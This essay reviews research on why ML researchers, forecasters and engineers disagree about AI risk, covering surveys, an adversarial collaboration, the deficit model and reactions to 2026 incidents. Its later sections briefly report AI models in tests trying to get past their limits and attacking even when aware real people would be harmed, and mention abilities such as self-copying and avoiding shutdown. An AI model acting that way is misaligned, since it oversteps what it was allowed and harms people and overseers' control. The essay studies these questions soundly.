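In a pilot study reported in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety by how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they found them. The researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers, and their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt. They liked the more philosophical essays least, although Gates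 and Burns thought those essays were excellent. Several researchers asked for empirical evidence and disliked a focus on existential risk.

Readers of the study pointed out that people can like an article without changing their minds. Steinhardt's posts hardly discuss existential risk, so researchers may have liked them partly because they contained less to disagree with. One reader also suspected that researchers were judging the authors' standing in the field as much as their arguments. An experiment could test this by telling half the participants that an essay is by a well-known engineer and the rest that the same essay is by a philosopher.

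### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were concerned experts and eleven were sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, so this is not a study of engineers. The participants read, held video calls and argued online for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

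During the project, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Many of the participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the project's arguments.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides also expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

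The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen, each with an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each step has a 25% chance instead, the chance of all five falls to about 0.1%, close to the sceptics' figure. So people can follow the same argument, differ moderately about every step and reach estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds. However, multiplying the steps underestimates the risk if other routes lead to the same catastrophe.

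Participants looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. That figure averages over both possible answers, so a surprising answer could close more of the gap. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them where theory had not. Another informative question for both sides was whether their peers would change their minds, which suggests that people take cues from colleagues as well as evidence.

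A journal version of the work, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in 2025, but there seems to be no later survey of the same 22 people. It would be worth asking the sceptics whether the break-ins of 2026 were the kind of demonstration they had in mind.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes an earlier, larger exchange in 2022 that also failed to produce agreement on most risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored the tournament's 169 participants on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so neither group could cite its record as evidence that it was right about the long term.

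Scholars who do joint research with their opponents seem to change their minds more often, at least by their own account. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. These scholars can often test a disagreement with an experiment, which isn't possible when the disagreement is about the year 2100.

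### How opinion moved after ChatGPT and coding agents

The sceptics' preference for demonstrations suggests that events might persuade technical people better than arguments do. Forecasts did change after ChatGPT appeared. According to *Expert Opinion*, an online summary, the median forecast for human-level AI in AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers moved 12 years earlier, from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

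The 2023 survey also drew on authors from more conferences, so ChatGPT may not explain the whole change. An earlier date doesn't mean that researchers had become more worried or started to think that AI would have goals. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

Asking the same people the same question twice gives better evidence, because a change in the answers can't come from a change in who took part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Panellists answered in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, while coding agents were improving rapidly.

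| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 points in nine months, although the institute had not set out to make them agree. This fits the idea that superforecasters respond to what they see happening. But of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. The question was about how important AI will be, and a person can expect AI to matter as much as electricity without expecting it to be dangerous.

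Using AI agents may have impressed programmers more than reading about them did. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that ordinary programmers started "feeling the AI" in 2025, when agents could do software tasks lasting hours. This is plausible, but they are campaigners and cite no survey. A programmer could also be impressed by what an agent can do and still think of it as a very good tool.

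Some AI researchers expect AI to become more than a tool. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Participants expected AI to change gradually from "assistants" or "tools" to "autonomous AI developers", and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Each was interviewed only once, so the study can't show whether the arrival of agents had changed anyone's mind.

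### The same break-ins, different theories

The incidents of summer 2026 were closer to the demonstrations the sceptics had asked for. In September, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described growing alarm inside the industry after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

Other people who knew the technology well fitted the incidents into theories they already had. On 21 September, the technology journalist Franzen (2026) wrote in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that he was more worried about humans using AI to "oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) treated the word "rogue" as unhelpful because it makes software sound human, but also reported that researchers were increasingly concerned. The security experts in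 Hall (2026), *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, thought people should respond to the incidents with tighter oversight rather than panic.

None of these reactions is unreasonable, since the break-ins involved both poor security and badly trained models. Someone who blames people for AI's dangers can add "people who misconfigure tests" without giving up her theory's central idea, the step that Kempton found to be so hard. An incident would make her reconsider only if it included something that should not happen if her theory were right. A good candidate is the finding that models attacked even when they could say that the attack would harm real people, since carelessness about a connection doesn't explain it.

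A few articles can't show how technical people as a whole reacted, but a survey taken before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents provides a useful baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 19 May and 10 June for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62% chance that an event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Asking the panel again would show whether the incidents changed these estimates, and adding a question about AI goals would show whether the incidents changed anyone's theory.

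Even if events persuade better, relying on them has drawbacks. Waiting for a demonstration, like answering "not yet" to the extinction statement, assumes that people will see the danger in time. People also focus on whatever has just happened, so a year of break-ins could lead them to neglect a slower danger that produces no news.

### Blaming disagreement on ignorance

Field recommends teaching sceptical experts the basic concepts of AI safety. Sociologists of science call the thinking behind such advice the "deficit model". It assumes that people reject what specialists tell them because they lack knowledge, and that teaching them will change their minds.

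Sociologists reject the model partly because greater knowledge often fails to produce agreement. In 2012, Dan Kahan and colleagues found that the Americans with the most scientific knowledge and the best numerical skills were the most divided over climate change along cultural lines, rather than the most worried about it. People also judge whether they can trust the specialists, and sometimes know things that the specialists don't.

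The sociologist Brian Wynne studied a dispute between scientists and sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills there, and the government restricted sales of sheep. Officials first said the restrictions would last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted for years. The scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, but the Cumbrian hills have acidic peat. The scientists also ran an experiment with sheep in fenced plots, which they later abandoned. Farmers had warned that hill sheep would not thrive there. The farmers knew less about radiation than the scientists, but they had good reasons to doubt what they were told.

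Several findings count against a simple deficit model, in which people are sceptical about AI because they lack information. Thirty of the 55 researchers who accepted Gates's first argument, one of the main claims of AI alignment, had never heard of the field. Before the Harvard event, people who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates as people who did not. The forecasters understood one another and still disagreed.

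*Why They Disagree*, a paper about AI debates on a popular podcast, suggests a more useful approach. It separates each side's premises into definitions, facts, causal claims and moral judgements. Two engineers who disagree about whether AI has goals may be using different definitions. If they agree on the definition, they may disagree about what training produces, and an experiment could help. Teaching one of them the term "instrumental convergence" will not settle a moral disagreement about whether new medicines are worth a 1% risk of catastrophe.

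Still, some gaps in knowledge can matter. Someone who is confident that programmers could fix a misbehaving model by deleting a faulty line is mistaken. One of Field's respondents said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Someone who dismisses safety researchers because he thinks they predict this is rejecting an argument that most of them don't make. Correcting him is worthwhile even if he then finds a better reason to disagree.

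Before teaching someone a fact they don't know, it makes sense to ask whether learning it would change their opinion. If it wouldn't, their ignorance of that fact is not why they disagree.

### What safety researchers could learn from engineers

Field also found that the safety researchers in the survey were less familiar than other respondents with some standard machine-learning concepts, especially the harder ones. The survey included about seven safety researchers, so the finding may not hold more widely, but it is a reason not to treat them as the only teachers.

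Field borrows Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophical approaches, which helps explain what each side can offer. People who take the engineering approach start with problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. Those who take the philosophical approach think about very advanced systems and work backwards, even if the scenario would be implausible today. People can miss dangers that appear only in more capable systems if they use the engineering approach, and the philosophical approach can lead them to predict dangers that no real system will ever pose.

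Engineers know a lot about how systems fail in practice. An experienced security engineer would block a program's internet connection, test the block, and set an alarm for anything that got through, rather than rely on telling the program that it has no access. Such precautions could have prevented or shortened Anthropic's break-ins, whatever the models' goals. They also protect against malicious users and careless colleagues, so people with opposite theories of AI can work on them together.

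The forecasters on the institute's panel also expected mundane failures. When they explained how AI might cause a major disaster by 2050, they most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and less often the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. People who maintain power grids and hospital software know which of those errors would spread and which an operator would catch, and few safety researchers have that experience.

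Safety researchers could also respond to the engineers' demand for evidence by making better predictions. Before a test, an engineer who blames the break-ins on configuration and a researcher who blames training could each write down how often they expect a model to cross its limits when it is configured correctly. Anthropic's tests on ordinary programming work suggest that this could be informative. Mythos 5 frequently tried to get past its limits in those tests, which one open connection can't easily explain. Its successor never did, which would be surprising if such behaviour were impossible to train away.
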